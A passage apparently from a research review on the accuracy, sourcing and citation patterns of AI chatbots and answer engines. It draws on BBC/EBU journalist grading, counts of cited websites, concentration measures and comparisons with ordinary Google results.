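The example also shows that a known answer can be ambiguous, since the two figures may both be right for different groups or periods. A good answer might report both and explain the difference, but it can't earn credit for that on a multiple-choice test whose key contains only what the BBC reported.

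Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates chatbots, asked four of them more than 3,100 questions about the news. In May 2026, it found that the answers with the strongest-looking citations were also the most likely to contain buried factual errors, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Forum AI graded the answers with its own model, so the result depends on that model's grading and on what counts as a strong-looking citation.

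Suzgun and colleagues also tested whether models would challenge a question with a false premise. They altered one detail in questions about US and Canadian news and added an answer option for insufficient information. One question asked what share of Project 2025's policies the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC article attributed the figure, 53%, to the Center for Progressive Reform, so a model that chose 53% accepted the wrong source. Accuracy fell from 88–96% on the ordinary questions to 70% for Grok 4 and 19% for GPT-5. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

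Noticing the falsehood did not guarantee a right answer. Claude flagged 78% of the false details but answered only 46% of the questions correctly, while Grok flagged 59% and answered more questions correctly than Claude did. Each model was given 100 deliberately misleading questions, so these results don't estimate how often ordinary users receive such answers. They do suggest that chatbots still tended to answer rather than decline, as the Tow Center had found a year earlier.

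### Journalists grading whole answers

Journalists can grade a whole answer even when no single page is the correct source. The BBC used this method in a study published in February 2025. It asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news and told them to use BBC articles where possible. According to Press Gazette, the BBC lifted its block on the companies' crawlers for the test, and journalists with expertise in the relevant topics graded the answers. They found significant problems in 51% of the answers and at least some problem in 91%. Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses* lists factual errors, sourcing and missing context as the most common problems.

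The BBC then ran a much larger study with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters from 18 countries tested the free versions of the same four assistants in 14 languages. They used a shared set of 30 questions from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each broadcaster collected answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025, using a prompt that asked the assistant to draw on that broadcaster's reporting where possible. In all, 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

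The journalists did not know which assistant had produced each answer. They rated it on five criteria:

- accuracy, including the accuracy of direct quotations
- sourcing, meaning whether the cited sources supported the claims
- the separation of opinion from fact
- editorialisation, meaning opinions that the assistant had added and a reader might attribute to the broadcaster
- context

For each criterion, the journalists recorded no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". An issue was significant if it made a material difference, which for accuracy meant that it could materially mislead the reader.

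| Assistant | Significant issue of any kind | Sourcing | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 14% |

Gemini accounts for much of the overall rate of significant sourcing problems. Across the other three assistants, about 18% of answers had such problems. The category also covers different failures, such as giving no direct link and citing a page that contradicts the claim. Gemini gave no direct link in 42% of its answers, which leaves the user with nothing to check.

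The prompt may have worsened Gemini's results. Journalists noted unverifiable or incorrect phrases such as "according to RTVE and other sources" in 54% of its answers. The EBU and BBC suggest that Gemini may have been responding superficially to the instruction to use a particular broadcaster. Questions without that instruction might produce fewer false attributions.

Accuracy varied much less between assistants than sourcing did. Each assistant had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of its answers. Outdated information was a common cause. When a Dutch broadcaster asked who the Pope was, Copilot named Francis and also gave the date of his death.

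### Missing context

Of the grading criteria, context comes closest to measuring omission. The journalists judged whether an answer gave "sufficient context and/or relevant perspectives to allow a non-expert reader to understand". The EBU and BBC explain that this covers the facts and opinions needed for a reader to understand the answer fully and for the answer to be fair. A grader could therefore mark down an answer for leaving something out, even if every statement in it was true.

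The journalists found significant gaps in context in 14% of answers and lesser gaps in another 31%. The assistants' scores for context differ sharply from their scores for sourcing. Copilot ties with Perplexity for the fewest significant sourcing problems, but its answers have significant gaps in context far more often than any other assistant's.

The Swedish broadcaster SVT suggests that Copilot did poorly on context because it gave the shortest answers. If so, brevity would help the sourcing score and hurt the context score, since a short answer has fewer claims that a source could fail to support but less room for background. The EBU and BBC did not test how much of the difference is due to length.

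Some of the missing context was on pages the assistants had used. When Czech Radio asked what China exports, Copilot drew on an article about a debate between two opposing views and reported only one of them. One answer is not enough to tell whether Copilot favours either side.

In another case, leaving out a number reversed the impression a statistic gave. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or about 11%. According to the cited source, researchers had recorded 219 disasters but had enough information to investigate only 29. Climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or about 86%. A strict claim check would also catch this error because the word "analysed" is false, but without that word the sentence would pass and still mislead the reader.

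Other gaps were visible only to a grader who already knew the story. When the Italian broadcaster Rai asked Copilot about the recovery of the sunken yacht *Bayesian*, the answer omitted that a diver had died during the preparations almost a month earlier, significantly delaying the work. Gemini told the Belgian broadcaster RTBF how long Vladimir Putin had been president, using two Kremlin pages and one from a Russian embassy. Those pages left out the constitutional changes that had allowed him to stay in office, so Gemini's answer did too.

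An engine can also treat its failure to find information as evidence that something did not happen. Perplexity told the Georgian broadcaster GPB that GPB's website had no information about Elon Musk making a Nazi salute, and concluded that, "according to 1tv.ge", Musk had not made one. It also told the Portuguese broadcaster RTP that RTP had published nothing on why people hate Tesla, although it had. A grader could check these statements and find them false, as with the AI Overview about Yo-Yo Ma.

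### How far the graders would agree

The EBU and BBC tried to make the grading consistent. They gave journalists written and video briefings, definitions, and examples of each level of severity. Afterwards, each broadcaster's project team checked that every significant issue was well evidenced and in the right category, and a central team reviewed the data again. But they did not publish a rate of agreement between graders, so we don't know how often two journalists would have rated the same answer the same way.

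The project team reviewed the significant issues that journalists reported, so it could remove a weak complaint about missing context but would have had no complaint to review if a journalist had missed the gap. The 14% figure may therefore underestimate significant gaps, although overly demanding graders could have inflated it.

Graders probably find it harder to agree on context than on support. Liu and colleagues' annotators, who usually agreed on support, could check the cited pages. To judge context, a grader must also imagine what a non-expert knows and decide which missing facts matter. The wording of the standard also varies. The journalists looked for "sufficient" context, whereas the BBC and European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a guide for developers, describes a good answer as providing "all relevant and necessary information". A journalist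 who applied the toolkit's wording literally would mark down more answers.

Differences between the broadcasters give some indirect evidence. The share of answers with significant gaps in context ranged from 4% to 24% across the 23 sets of grades, each covering about 120 answers. If the true rate were 14% everywhere, chance alone would put most of the sets between about 8% and 20%. Some of the remaining variation could come from differences in how strictly the journalists graded, but the assistants may also have given fuller answers in some languages. Each broadcaster graded only the answers to its own prompts, so the data can't separate these two explanations. German broadcasters could have tested this by grading each other's answers.

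The same uncertainty affects the BBC's evidence of improvement. Among answers graded by BBC journalists, the share with significant problems of any kind fell from 51% in the first study to 37% in the second, and the share with significant gaps in context fell from 22% to 13%. The second study used free versions in place of some paid ones, which might be expected to worsen the results, but it also asked fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which are difficult for the assistants. The fall may be real, but it doesn't measure how much any one product improved.

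### The broadcasters' interest, and the limits of news

The broadcasters that graded the answers want AI companies to change how they use news. Alongside their results, the EBU and BBC call for publishers to have more control over their content, for prominent links to the original and for action from regulators. CBC/Radio-Canada, which supplied two of the 22 participants, is among the Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Hiding the assistants' names prevented graders from favouring one company over another, but it would not have prevented a general tendency to judge AI answers harshly.

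Readers can still check the examples, and many of the errors are obvious. Bias is a greater risk when journalists grade context, because they may regard detail from the broadcaster's coverage as essential. The studies also have no human baseline. The same graders might have found missing context in short news bulletins too, if they had assessed them without knowing who wrote them.

In *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026), the Polish readership research organisation PBC reports that its replication of the international study produced similar results. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes audits in which chatbots got facts right but failed on context and judgement. These later reports make it less likely that the problem is specific to the EBU's members, but a replication that uses the same criteria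 has the same ambiguities.

News is an unusual domain for judging omission because a journalist who has followed a story may know most of its main facts and disputes, as Rai's grader knew about the diver. On a medical question with dozens of trials, even an expert may not remember them all, and will not notice if the engine omits the ones they have forgotten.

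## Counts of which websites are cited

Counting the websites that answers cite is much quicker than having journalists grade the answers, because a program can collect the links without anyone reading the text. Researchers have counted hundreds of thousands of citations this way. However, a link counts the same whether the cited page supports or contradicts the sentence in the answer.

### From links to a ranking

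To count citations, researchers first need a set of answers. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) used 24,069 conversations from AI Search Arena, a platform where people put a question to two answer engines and choose the better answer. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) used 712 questions on politics, health and the environment. A program entered each question on the public websites of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity rather than through their developer interfaces, which can give different answers.

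The next step is to extract the links and find out where they lead. *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (Żatuchin, 2026) covers 131,514 links from answers about 66 companies, including 23,027 Gemini links that went through a Google redirect address. If counted as a site, that address would have been the most cited, with about four times as many citations as Wikipedia. Żatuchin replaced it with the site name recorded in each link's title.

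The researcher then reduces each address to a website. The English and Polish editions of Wikipedia have different hosts, en.wikipedia.org and pl.wikipedia.org, but share the domain wikipedia.org. Żatuchin's 23,399 hosts belonged to 21,033 domains. Grouping them by domain made vz.lt, a business newspaper's domain, the leading site for questions in Lithuanian, because it gained the citations of its subdomains.

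How researchers sort sites into types can matter as much as how they count citations. Allaham and Diakopoulos report that government websites received 33.0% of the citations to the 25 most-cited sites. Their government category includes PubMed and PubMed Central, a US government database and archive of journal articles. Moving those two to the academic category would roughly halve the government share and double the academic share.

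### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the share of citations that go to the top 10, 20 or 25 domains. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) takes every cited domain into account by adding up the squares of their shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

An engine that cited only one site would score 1, and one that spread its citations evenly over 1,000 sites would score 0.001. A third measure, the Gini coefficient, is the average difference between two cited sites' citation counts, divided by twice the average count. It is 0 when every cited site has the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a few sites have nearly all of them.

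The measures can disagree. Suppose that two engines each produce 100 citations:

| | Engine A | Engine B |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 25 to each of four sites | 50 to one site and one to each of 50 others |
| Share of the top site | 25% | 50% |
| HHI | 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 | 0.5² + 50 × 0.01² = 0.255 |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.48 |

The HHI is almost the same for A and B, but the Gini coefficient makes B look far more concentrated, even though B cites 51 sites and A only four. An engine can therefore raise its Gini coefficient by citing more small sites once each, which most people would call an increase in variety. All three measures also exclude sites the engine never cited.

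### News outlets in real conversations

Yang's data covers 366,087 links from 12 models made by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, collected between March and May 2025. News outlets received 9.0% of the links, but Perplexity produced about 70% of all links, so that figure mostly reflects Perplexity's citations.

| | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| News share of all links | 19.1% | 7.9% | 7.7% |
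| News outlets cited | 707 | 881 | 1,430 |
| Top 20 outlets' share of news links | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| High-quality outlets | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |

OpenAI's models gave news a larger share of their links than Google's or Perplexity's did, but they averaged fewer than two links per answer. That works out to about 0.34 news links per answer, the lowest of the three, compared with 0.37 for Google and 0.72 for Perplexity.

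OpenAI's news links are also the most concentrated. Reuters received 22.8% of them and the Associated Press 12.2%. Perplexity has a higher Gini coefficient than Google, even though its top 20 outlets receive a smaller share of its links. Yang attributes this to the many outlets that Perplexity cited only once or twice, as Engine B did in the example. The HHI shows the difference in concentration more clearly. Calculated from the published shares, it is about 0.08 for OpenAI and at most about 0.013 for Google and Perplexity.

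Licensing deals may partly explain which outlets OpenAI's models cite. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) lists OpenAI's deals with *Time*, *Le Monde* and Prisa Media, which publishes *El País* and the sports newspaper *AS*. All four titles are among the 20 outlets that OpenAI's models cited most, and none is in the top 20 for Google or Perplexity. But a deal doesn't guarantee citations. *Time* had also signed with Perplexity but is not in its top 20, and *The Wall Street Journal* is missing from OpenAI's top 20 even though its owner, News Corp, had a deal with OpenAI.

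Yang measured an outlet's political leaning by who shared its links on Twitter, using a panel of users whose accounts researchers had matched to voter records. Outlets shared mostly by Democrats counted as left-leaning, and those shared mostly by Republicans as right-leaning. Most citations went to outlets in the centre, but left-leaning outlets received far more than right-leaning ones from all three companies.

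This method classifies *The New York Times*, CNN and *The Guardian* as centrist, and *El País*, *Le Monde* and the Chinese portal Sina as left-leaning. Some of the apparent left lean may therefore come from foreign outlets whose American readers on Twitter were mostly Democrats. That would help explain why answers to users in Russia and Mexico had about ten percentage points more left-leaning citations than answers to users in the United States. It probably doesn't explain the whole lean, since the baseline for American users in Yang's regression is still 18.5% left-leaning citations and 2.5% right-leaning.

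Yang concludes that these patterns come mainly from the AI systems and not from the questions. The regression adjusts for the questions, but not for how many relevant pages each outlet had published or which of those pages an engine could read. People asked about topics such as AI models, diets and video games. If right-leaning outlets had published few pages on these topics, an engine with no political preference would also have cited those outlets rarely.

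Yang measured the quality of outlets with ratings that combine the judgements of fact-checkers and rating services. Outlets rated as high-quality dominate the citations for all three companies. The one prominent exception is indiatimes.com, the home of *The Times of India*, which has a low rating but is the news domain that Google's models cited most.

Users did not seem to mind which outlets an answer cited. In the 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news and the user picked a winner, neither the quality nor the political leaning of the outlets had a statistically significant association with the choice. Users tended to prefer longer answers. But since about nine in ten rated citations went to high-quality outlets, few users can have faced a choice between good and bad sources, and a modest preference for good ones could have gone undetected.

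### AI-generated pages among the sources

The four engines that Allaham and Diakopoulos tested linked to 26,266 different pages on 7,675 websites. The 25 most-cited websites received 23.8% of the citations, while 59.1% of the websites appeared only once. The researchers were able to extract the text of 19,154 pages and ran it through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Pangram classed 3,056 of these pages, about 16%, as likely or highly likely to be AI-generated.

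They had tested the detector beforehand. It made no mistakes on 200 texts that people had written before 2022 or on 200 that recent language models had produced. They then gave it 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had exposed as publishers of AI-generated material, and it missed 33 of them, or 31.4%. This error rate assumes that all 105 really were AI-generated, which the researchers could not confirm. If Pangram missed the same share of AI-generated pages among the cited sources and never flagged a human text, the true figure would be:

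16% / (1 − 0.314) ≈ 23%

False alarms would inflate the figure, but probably not by much. Pangram flagged none of the 200 human texts in the test, so its real false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1.5%, which would account for only one or two of the 16 percentage points. A more serious concern is that the test texts may not resemble the cited pages. The human texts were research abstracts, Wikipedia articles, Reddit posts and news stories, whereas many of the flagged pages come from small sites about health and the environment. The test also can't show how Pangram classifies a page that a person wrote and then polished with AI.

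Most of the flagged pages come from little-known sites, and the 25 most-cited websites account for only 2.9% of them. Pangram flagged all 62 cited pages from iere.org and all 28 from factually.co, which calls itself an "AI-powered research tool". An engine that cites factually.co is summarising another system's summary, so its answer is unlikely to include evidence that the first summary left out. Pangram also flagged 35 of the 78 cited pages from *The Times of India*, an established publisher, and no other site supplied more of Gemini's flagged pages on politics.

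Copilot had the highest share of AI-generated pages, at 27.8%, and the least concentrated citations, with 15.6% going to its top 25 websites. For the other three engines, AI-generated pages made up 7.3% to 14.7%, and the top 25 websites received 28% to 32% of citations. Four engines are too few to establish a general rule linking low concentration to AI-generated pages. The link is plausible, though, because an engine that cites more obscure websites will come across more of the sites where such pages are common, so low concentration is not always a good sign.

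### Company websites and third-party pages

In *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted 160,860 citations from DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao and Alibaba's Qwen. In June and July 2026, they put 614 questions to each engine's website and app, three times each. The questions covered 21 industries, from restaurants and home appliances to law and healthcare.

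Most citations went to third-party pages. News media received 28.8% of the citations, industry portals 24.1%, and social media and independent creators 16.4%. Companies' own websites received 12.9% and government sites 4.5%, although the government share rose to 14.7% for legal questions. Żatuchin found a similar pattern outside China. In answers about companies in 12 European languages, 17.6% of the links went to websites associated with those companies. That category is broad and can include a dealer's site. Żatuchin withdrew an earlier, stricter estimate of ownership because it could not be reproduced.

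The Chinese engines differ greatly in how concentrated their citations are. On the Doubao app, a single domain received 28.6% of the citations and the HHI was 0.094. That domain accounts for most of the index (0.286 squared is 0.082). Zhen and colleagues connect this to Douyin, ByteDance's video platform. On DeepSeek, the top domain received about 5% of the citations and the HHI was about 0.01.

The study also measured how many of the listed pages an answer visibly used. DeepSeek and Yuanbao place numbered markers in their text, which allowed the researchers to match listed sources to passages. On these two engines, 39.3% of the listed pages had no marker. The researchers call these "silent citations", and a count based on the lists would still include them. Markers are an imperfect measure of influence, since an engine may have drawn on a silent page or taken very little from a marked one.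 *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* also warns that the most-cited domains do not necessarily shape answers most, and it reports a lower average influence for news pages than for encyclopedia pages.

Both audits come from businesses with an interest in the subject. Zhen and colleagues work for a firm that monitors AI search, and Żatuchin is affiliated with Rankfor.AI, which develops tools for tracking brands in AI answers. Both audits make their counting rules public, so others can criticise them. A marketing firm's ranking published without such rules is useful only as a lead, because a redirect address or a choice of grouping could have produced it.

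### Differences between engines

A difference between two engines is more convincing if it appears in several studies. *Ask Again* (2026), a study of how the lists in answers change when someone repeats a question, adds a third set of concentration figures.

| | OpenAI or ChatGPT | Google or Gemini | Perplexity | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient, news only (Yang) | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 | Not tested |
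| Gini coefficient, all sites (Allaham and Diakopoulos) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Gini coefficient, all sites (*Ask Again*) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.58 | Not tested |
| Links per answer (Yang) | 1.8 | 4.7 | 9.3 | Not tested |
| Links per answer (Allaham and Diakopoulos) | 14.7 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 8.4 |

OpenAI's systems have the highest Gini coefficient in all three studies, while the order of Google and Perplexity varies. OpenAI's systems rank highest both where they attach the fewest links and where they attach the most, so the number of links can't easily explain the result. However, in the study by Allaham and Diakopoulos, Perplexity's top 25 websites took a slightly larger share than ChatGPT's (31.6% against 29.9%). *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found a higher share of popular domains in ordinary search than in generated answers, so answers are not always more concentrated.

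The number of links per answer is much less stable. OpenAI's systems gave the fewest links in Yang's data but the most on the ChatGPT website, which could be due to a change in the product or the different interface. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that 82% of Grok's answers and 38% of Gemini's cited no website.

Wikipedia's high rank is more consistent across studies. Its English edition was the most-cited website in Allaham and Diakopoulos's study, with 3.6% of citations. Wikipedia was also the most-cited site in 11 of the 12 languages Żatuchin studied, with 3.7% to 5.7% of citations.

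The same engine can cite different sites for the same question. Zhen and colleagues compared each Chinese engine's app with its website by dividing the number of domains that both cited for a question by the number that either cited. The average overlap was about 0.51 for Doubao and DeepSeek, 0.30 for Yuanbao and 0.19 for Qwen. Some of the difference between app and website may be ordinary variation between runs. In *Ask Again*, repeating a question produced an average overlap of 0.54 for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.85 for Perplexity. Zhen and colleagues pooled their three runs before comparing and did not report how much the runs differed on a single interface, so the effect of switching from website to app is uncertain.

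### What a low count can mean

A count of citations doesn't show how often an engine leaves out a website that has useful material. If an engine cites a medical charity's website in 10 of 10,000 answers, it has missed nothing if the site has useful material on only those 10 questions, but if the site has useful material on 1,000 questions, the engine has left it out of 99% of the answers where it would have been useful.

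The Chinese data shows how much a site's scope affects its citation count. Companies' own websites received 20,510 citations across 6,589 domains, about three each. Social media and independent creators received 26,089 citations across only 68 domains, about 384 each. A manufacturer's website is useful mainly for questions about that manufacturer, while a large social platform has posts on almost everything, so a low count for the manufacturer doesn't indicate that the engine overlooked it.

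A site can also be cited rarely because it blocks the engine's crawler. Website owners use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages they may visit. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 6.5% of the million most popular websites blocked the crawler that fetches pages for ChatGPT's users, while 4.0% blocked Google's ordinary search crawler. Some news outlets blocked every major AI crawler except that of a company with a licence. Several chatbots rarely or never cited the BBC, possibly because it restricts crawlers. The BBC has also threatened Perplexity with legal action, as Suzgun and colleagues note.

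Publishers' restrictions on AI crawlers can skew the evidence available to an engine. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared the robots.txt files of reputable news sites and misinformation sites. Among sites that had such a file, 61.3% of the reputable ones named at least one AI crawler, compared with 12.3% of the misinformation sites, and the reputable sites were substantially more likely to restrict access. An engine that obeyed these files and treated all the remaining pages alike would lose more good reporting than bad because of the publishers' restrictions rather than its own ranking.

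The remaining possibility is that the engine could reach relevant pages on the site but did not use them. To distinguish this from the other explanations, a researcher needs to know which pages were relevant and whether the engine could reach them, and a list of citations shows neither.

A high count can also hide omissions. Suppose the papers for all five trials in the earlier example are on ScienceDirect, the third most-cited website in the study by Allaham and Diakopoulos. An answer that cites the two positive trials and an answer that cites two of the null trials would each add two citations to ScienceDirect's total. The ranking of websites would be the same, but the two answers would lead a patient to opposite conclusions about the treatment.

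## Cited sources compared with ordinary search results

To find sources that a generative search engine could have cited but didn't, researchers can enter the same question into an ordinary search engine and compare its results with the pages the answer cites. If Google's first page lists a trial that found no effect and the answer doesn't mention it, the answer may have left out relevant evidence, and researchers can read the page to check.

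Comparing citations with ordinary search results can also change how a citation count is interpreted. Yang found that Google's models cited left-leaning news outlets far more often than right-leaning ones. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, compared AI Overviews with ordinary Google results and found that the overviews cited fewer left-leaning sources and more right-leaning and centrist ones. Both findings can be true if Google's ordinary results lean further left than its AI answers. The two studies rated outlets differently and tested different Google products, so this is only one possible reading.

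### Measuring overlap

A common measure of overlap is the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of pages on both lists by the number on either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose an answer cites nine pages, a search returns nine, and three are on both lists. Together the lists contain 9 + 9 − 3 = 15 different pages. The similarity is therefore 3/15, or 0.20, even though a third of the pages the answer cites also appear in the search results.

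The score also depends on the length of the lists and on what counts as a match. An answer that cites only three pages can score at most 3 out of 10, or 0.30, against ten search results, even if all three pages are among them. If an answer cites one Reuters article and the search returns another, the two count as a match when researchers compare websites but not when they compare pages.

### How much the lists overlap

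*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* compares three Google products: ordinary search, AI Overviews, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with search switched on. Its researchers assembled 11,500 queries, including 5,000 from real users, 1,500 about products and 1,000 debate questions, and collected the responses on 7 and 8 December 2025. All three products returned sources for 7,439 of the queries.

The average similarity was 0.18 between AI Overviews and ordinary results, 0.16 between Gemini and ordinary results, and only 0.11 between AI Overviews and Gemini, although Google makes both. Each product returned about nine sources per query, so a similarity of 0.18 means nearly three shared pages. AI Overviews were most similar to ordinary results on debate questions (0.24) and least similar on product keywords (0.08).

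Some of the difference is random. When the researchers ran 100 queries twice at the same time, the two lists had a similarity of 0.78 for ordinary search, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. These figures are far above 0.18, so randomness can't explain most of the gap between products.

Trivial edits to a query, such as replacing "what is" with "what's" or removing a question mark, also changed the sources. The researchers measured the change with rank-biased overlap, which resembles Jaccard similarity but gives more weight to the top of each list. Compared with repeating the same query, the edits lowered the overlap by 29% for AI Overviews, 14% for ordinary search and 4% for Gemini.

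Xu and colleagues measured what share of the websites cited in 7,583 AI Overviews, which contained 61,212 citations, also appeared in the search results on the same page. On average, 31.5% of an overview's cited websites were among the first five results, 48.0% among the first ten, and 70.2% anywhere on the first page. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, found similar shares with a different set of queries.

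Overlap was lower still for shopping advice. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues sent four AI systems 1,000 requests to rank products and services, such as laptops and airlines. For at least half of the requests, GPT-4o cited no website from Google's top ten results.

| Study | Lists compared | Unit | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* | AI Overviews and about nine ordinary results | Pages | Jaccard 0.18 |
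| Chen and colleagues | Four AI systems and Google's top ten | Websites | Jaccard 0.04 (GPT-4o) to 0.15 (Perplexity) |
| Kirsten and colleagues | AI Overviews and Google's top ten | Websites | 47% of cited websites |
| Kirsten and colleagues | AI Overviews and Google's top 100 | Websites | 73% of cited websites |
| Xu and colleagues | AI Overviews and the top ten links | Websites | 48% of cited websites |
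| Xu and colleagues | AI Overviews and the whole first page | Websites | 70% of cited websites |

The figures of 70% and 0.18 conflict less than they appear to. Matching websites is easier than matching pages, and the share of an answer's citations that also appear in the search results is higher than the Jaccard similarity of the same two lists, unless every search result is also cited. The first page of search results was also much longer in the study by Xu and colleagues, who collected 241,710 links from it, or about 32 per query.

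In the study by Kirsten and colleagues, about a quarter of the websites that AI Overviews cited were missing from Google's first 100 results. Query rewriting is one likely reason, because the baseline search uses the user's wording but the engine may reword the query before searching.

These comparisons also exclude answers without links, so they would miss answers on a sensitive subject if an engine left out its sources. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews showed references in only 50% of answers about Covid, compared with 92% of answers on other subjects. They used only 74 Covid queries, repeated across many countries, so the 50% may not hold for other Covid questions.

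### Which websites gain and lose

In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, the 1,000 most popular websites supplied 37.8% of ordinary results, 36.5% of the sources in AI Overviews and 27.9% of Gemini's. The first source listed came from one of those websites for 52.7% of queries in ordinary search and 40.0% in AI Overviews, a wider gap than for all sources combined. Kirsten and colleagues also found that the top 1,000 made up a slightly smaller share of websites in AI Overviews (34%) than in ordinary results (38%).

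Xu and colleagues found that AI Overviews spread their citations across hosts more evenly than the first page of search results spread its links. The ten most frequent hosts received 29.7% of the citations in AI Overviews, compared with 54.5% of first-page links. Much of the first page's concentration probably comes from social media and video platforms, which supplied 49.9% of its links but only 14.2% of the citations in AI Overviews.

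Aral and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about popularity. They sent identical English queries to Google in 2024 and 2025, simulating searches from 243 countries. AI Overviews linked to the top 1,000 websites more often than ordinary results did, and to less popular websites less often. Their popularity list came from Cisco, which ranks sites by how often devices on its network look them up. The other studies used the Tranco list, so a website could be in the top 1,000 on one list but not the other.

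The evidence that AI Overviews neglect the least popular websites is mixed. Of the domains in AI Overviews, 23.3% were missing from Cisco's list of the top million, compared with 21.2% of those in ordinary results, which suggests that AI Overviews include a slightly larger share of obscure websites. The published comparison may point the other way because it averages the shares for each query in each country. The present evidence doesn't establish whether AI Overviews favour large or small websites.

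The type of website cited matters more for what an answer leaves out. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* found that both AI products were less likely than ordinary search to return pages from government or educational sites, and more likely to return pages from Google's own sites, especially YouTube. For questions about American politicians, they cited sites such as congress.gov less often. AI Overviews relied more on news outlets such as *The New York Times* and Politico, while Gemini relied more on Grokipedia and Fandom, which hosts fan-written wikis. An answer based on news coverage may describe a politician's controversies well but omit the voting record. The researchers compared only the sources, so they did not test whether this happened.

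Chen and colleagues sorted the sources for 300 consumer-electronics questions into independent media, company websites and social platforms.

| | Independent media | Company websites | Social platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 41% | 26% | 34% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65% | 34% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 35% | 8% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 50% | 39% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 46% | 8% |

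(For the AI systems, some entries are what remains after subtracting the published shares from 100%.)

All four AI systems used less social content than Google and more content from companies and independent media. Someone choosing headphones might see professional reviews but miss owners' complaints that the battery failed after a year. Whether that is a loss depends on how reliable the complaints are. The AI systems' sources also varied with the user's purpose. Independent media supplied 59% to 86% of them when the user was comparing products, while company websites supplied 52% to 68% when the user wanted to buy one.

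The AI systems also cited newer pages. For questions about cars, the median cited page was between 148 and 217 days old, depending on the system, compared with 493 days for Google's results. Chen and colleagues could date only 44% of Google's pages, so the exact gap is uncertain. A preference for recent pages helps with prices and new models, but it could exclude an old reliability test that nobody has repeated.

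### The dispute over credibility

Xu and colleagues measured credibility with a score from 0 to 1 that combines several expert and crowd ratings of news websites. Reuters scores 1.000, *The New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. Websites cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.732, and first-page links averaged 0.611.

Aral and colleagues found fewer high-credibility and more low-credibility sources in AI Overviews than in ordinary results, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), which assesses news outlets. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* applied the same ratings to the sources returned for questions about members of the US Congress and the runners-up for their seats. Websites with medium or low credibility supplied 11.4% of the sources in AI Overviews, 15.0% of Gemini's and 10.6% of ordinary results. The difference between AI Overviews and ordinary results was less than one percentage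 point, and MBFC had rated only about half of the sources.

Political subject matter doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. AI Overviews still scored higher on the trending searches that Xu and colleagues classed as politics, at 0.737 against 0.636. They scored higher in all 19 study categories, although the difference was not statistically significant in three small ones. However, a trending political search is usually about a current event, while the questions about politicians asked what each person was known for.

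The choice of rating scale doesn't explain AI Overviews' advantage either. When Xu and colleagues repeated their comparison with MBFC ratings, AI Overviews still scored higher. Of the two other measures they tried, one showed a very small advantage for AI Overviews, and the other, based on the links between news websites, showed no significant difference.

These checks also show how much the result depends on which websites are rated. For each check, Xu and colleagues recalculated their original score using only the websites that the other measure also rated. The advantage of AI Overviews on this score was 0.133 for websites with an MBFC rating, but only 0.008 and 0.005 for websites covered by the other two measures. This may be because those two measures cover fewer of the social platforms that fill much of the first page.

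Missing scores are a problem throughout. Xu and colleagues had scores for 60.4% of citations and 48.6% of first-page links. If the unscored links on both sides had an average credibility of 0.5, the overall averages would be:

AI Overviews: 0.604 × 0.732 + 0.396 × 0.5 ≈ 0.64

First page: 0.486 × 0.611 + 0.514 × 0.5 ≈ 0.55

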